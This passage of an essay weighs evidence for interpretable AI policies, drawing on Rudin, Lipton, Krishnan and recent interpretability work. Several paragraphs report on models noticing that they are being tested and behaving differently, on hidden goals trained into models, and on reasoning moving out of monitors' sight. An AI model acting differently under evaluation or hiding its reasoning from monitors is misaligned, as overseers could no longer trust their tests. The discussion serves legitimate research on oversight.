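Some of these benefits come from the model being small and public. A secret decision tree would be as hard to challenge as a secret neural network, and people would make as few typing errors with a two-input neural network as with the three rules.

### Does "interpretable" mean one thing?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that people want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that they call models interpretable because of different properties. Lipton also questions the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In a linear model with 10,000 weights, every weight is visible, but nobody could keep track of them all.

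The policies in earlier experiments differ in this way. A person can work out the Minecraft helper's next action by hand from its four-leaf tree. With a concept-based policy, they can see which concepts it detected, but usually not how it detected them or why they led to the action. Rudin's range of interpretable models also includes some that only have to obey a simple constraint, such as a risk score that can never fall when the number of past crimes rises. That constraint rules out one kind of absurd result but leaves the rest of the model hard to understand.

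Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability will work, because its meaning depends on the field. For tabular data, a short list of rules often suits people because they can handle only about seven things at once.

This is a reasonable reply for any particular case, such as the three rules for predicting rearrest, but it doesn't support the general claim that interpretable policies are better. Nobody can test that claim until someone specifies who should be able to do what with the policy, for example predict its next action or check whether it uses race.

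### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age. The main evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results made a bigger difference, because they helped the researchers correct the data and discover false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models they found were small and used features refined this way.

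Rudin has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Her experience is long, but it comes mostly from fields whose data suit simple models.

The evidence on agents is mixed. In Overcooked, the neural network started well ahead of the readable tree, though it had also trained with far more partners. The object-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues matched ordinary networks at Atari games, but they read the positions of objects from the game's memory. Choosing concepts carefully can reduce the loss in performance, as it did in the key-and-door game. We can't tell from these results how much performance an agent would lose with a readable policy if it had to make sense of a real street or a long legal document.

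The outlook is worse for the largest models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) see some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. They work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to judge, but they give no figures for the cost.

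Ordinary neural networks may be easier to interpret than people thought. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata argues that most neurons in large language models respond to one central concept and related ones. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function.

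If this holds up, developers could get some interpretability without giving up any performance, because they would not have to change the model. Mowshowitz considers the result important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. A list of what each neuron responds to is still very different from a rule that someone can follow from the situation to the action.

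### Could testing do the same job?

Krishnan (2020) objects that other methods, such as testing, may achieve what people want from interpretability. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials showed that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem only if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it learned from, or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. If a good record in testing achieved both, interpretability would add little.

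One reply is that tests can miss rare failures. An agent that fails in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, and this holds only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet later. Few testers would think of hiding the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent unless they had seen that the agent was following it. The researchers ran that test because they had read the policy, and the result confirmed their reading.

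A more recent reply is that an AI may recognise a test and behave differently. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

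This is good evidence against relying on behaviour alone. It doesn't prove that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because subtracting the pattern could have had other effects. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty in this kind of work.

The example also gives little support to the case for interpretable policies. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but partial access to its workings was enough. So Krishnan may still be right that people can do without an interpretable policy, even if they need other methods besides testing.

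### A true account that does not help

An accurate account of a policy may still not help people. The Minecraft trees were accurate but saved players no time, and the Overcooked agent's announcements were true but often quickly out of date. In the railway experiment, people did not give a lower rating to an AI that seemed to rely on the background. Besides an accurate explanation, people need the time to read it, the knowledge to judge it and the means to act on it.

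Defenders of interpretable policies can reply that these experiments gave the policy to the wrong person or at the wrong moment. A developer with a free afternoon might make good use of a tree that a player has no time to read. This is plausible, but it changes what the policy is supposed to be good for. The case for interpretable policies often runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

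| Claim | Who reads the policy | Fair comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions now | The person working with the agent | The same agent with its policy shown or hidden, assigned at random | How good the final decisions are, and how long they take |
| Better correction later | A user or developer | A readable policy that people can edit, against the best available opaque policy with the usual ways of correcting it | Performance in new situations, over the whole time the agent is in use |
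| Better outside scrutiny | An auditor, a court or someone affected by a decision | Auditors who can read the policy, against auditors who can only run tests, on systems with and without planted faults | Faults found, false alarms and wrong decisions overturned |

The measure for immediate decisions is what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of an explanation. Comparing people's decisions with the same policy shown and hidden does not measure any performance lost in making that policy readable. A developer choosing between a readable agent and a more capable opaque one would need to compare the two directly.

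For corrections, it matters how long the agent stays in use. Suppose an opaque agent makes five mistakes a day. A readable one starts at seven, but after ten days its users have found and fixed enough faults to bring this down to three. By then it has made 20 more mistakes than the opaque agent would have, and it needs another ten days to catch up. If the developer replaces the agent every two weeks, the opaque one is the better choice. The same is true if retraining could have fixed the opaque agent just as quickly. (These numbers are invented.)

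A policy can also support one claim without the others. A defendant who can read a risk score may be able to prove that a clerk entered the wrong age, even if judges who use that score decide no better on average. The path drawn through the maze in Fok and Weld's example helps people make the immediate decision, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about how the AI found the path.

### An audit with planted faults

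Guo and colleagues demonstrate on a small scale how to measure the value of an explanation for auditing. They trained two language models on online comments, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data that did not. For each test comment, they picked one model at random to continue the text. An auditor had to decide from the comment and its continuation whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

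The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a one- or two-sentence description of each feature, based on texts that activated it. The auditor saw between one and five of these descriptions, starting with the most important. Qwen3-14B also acted as the auditor, so no people took part.

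| Features shown | Gain in accuracy over no features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

With five features, the simulated auditor therefore got about four more verdicts right in every 100. An ideal reasoner would have gained far more, nearly all of it from the first three features. The simulated auditor kept improving after the third feature but still fell well short of the ideal, so it was making poor use of what it saw.

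The comparison is flawed because the instructions that came with the features also told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, while the instructions without features did not. This extra wording probably had little effect, since accuracy did not change when the auditor saw only one feature.

A four-point gain in accuracy could matter more in a real audit, because an auditor would look at many outputs from the same model before reaching a verdict. Suppose an auditor is right about 56% of single outputs without explanations and 60% with them. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 outputs would be right about 89% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. But the auditor could also reach 98% without explanations by reading about 290 outputs, so the explanations would save work but wouldn't be necessary for finding the fault. Extra reading would help less if errors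 repeated across outputs.

The demonstration concerns post-hoc explanations of models that nobody can read, so it provides no direct evidence about interpretable policies. To test interpretable policies in an equivalent way, researchers would plant faults in decision trees and in neural networks of similar ability, then compare how many faults human auditors found in each.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

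Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have also begun to ask what people can do with their results. Nanda and colleagues report that their team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress partly by how accurately the features could reconstruct a model's internal activity. The scores improved, but the team changed course because it could not tell what a better score allowed anyone to do.

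Practical tasks were more informative. Classifiers built from interpretable features generally performed no better on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends choosing a task with a clear result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and trying the simplest methods first.

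In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehaved.

Lindsey's reasons bear on Krishnan's objection. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but models may now do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

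*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. The method trains one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not mention it.

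Rudin's objection applies here, because the descriptions are a separate account of a model that people still cannot read. Training rewards descriptions from which the pattern can be rebuilt, but those descriptions can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. The tool seems useful for suggesting what to investigate, but a description on its own would be weak evidence in a dispute over what a model had done.

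Outside auditors can use such tools only if a company gives them access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Depending on the assessment, they may see training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.
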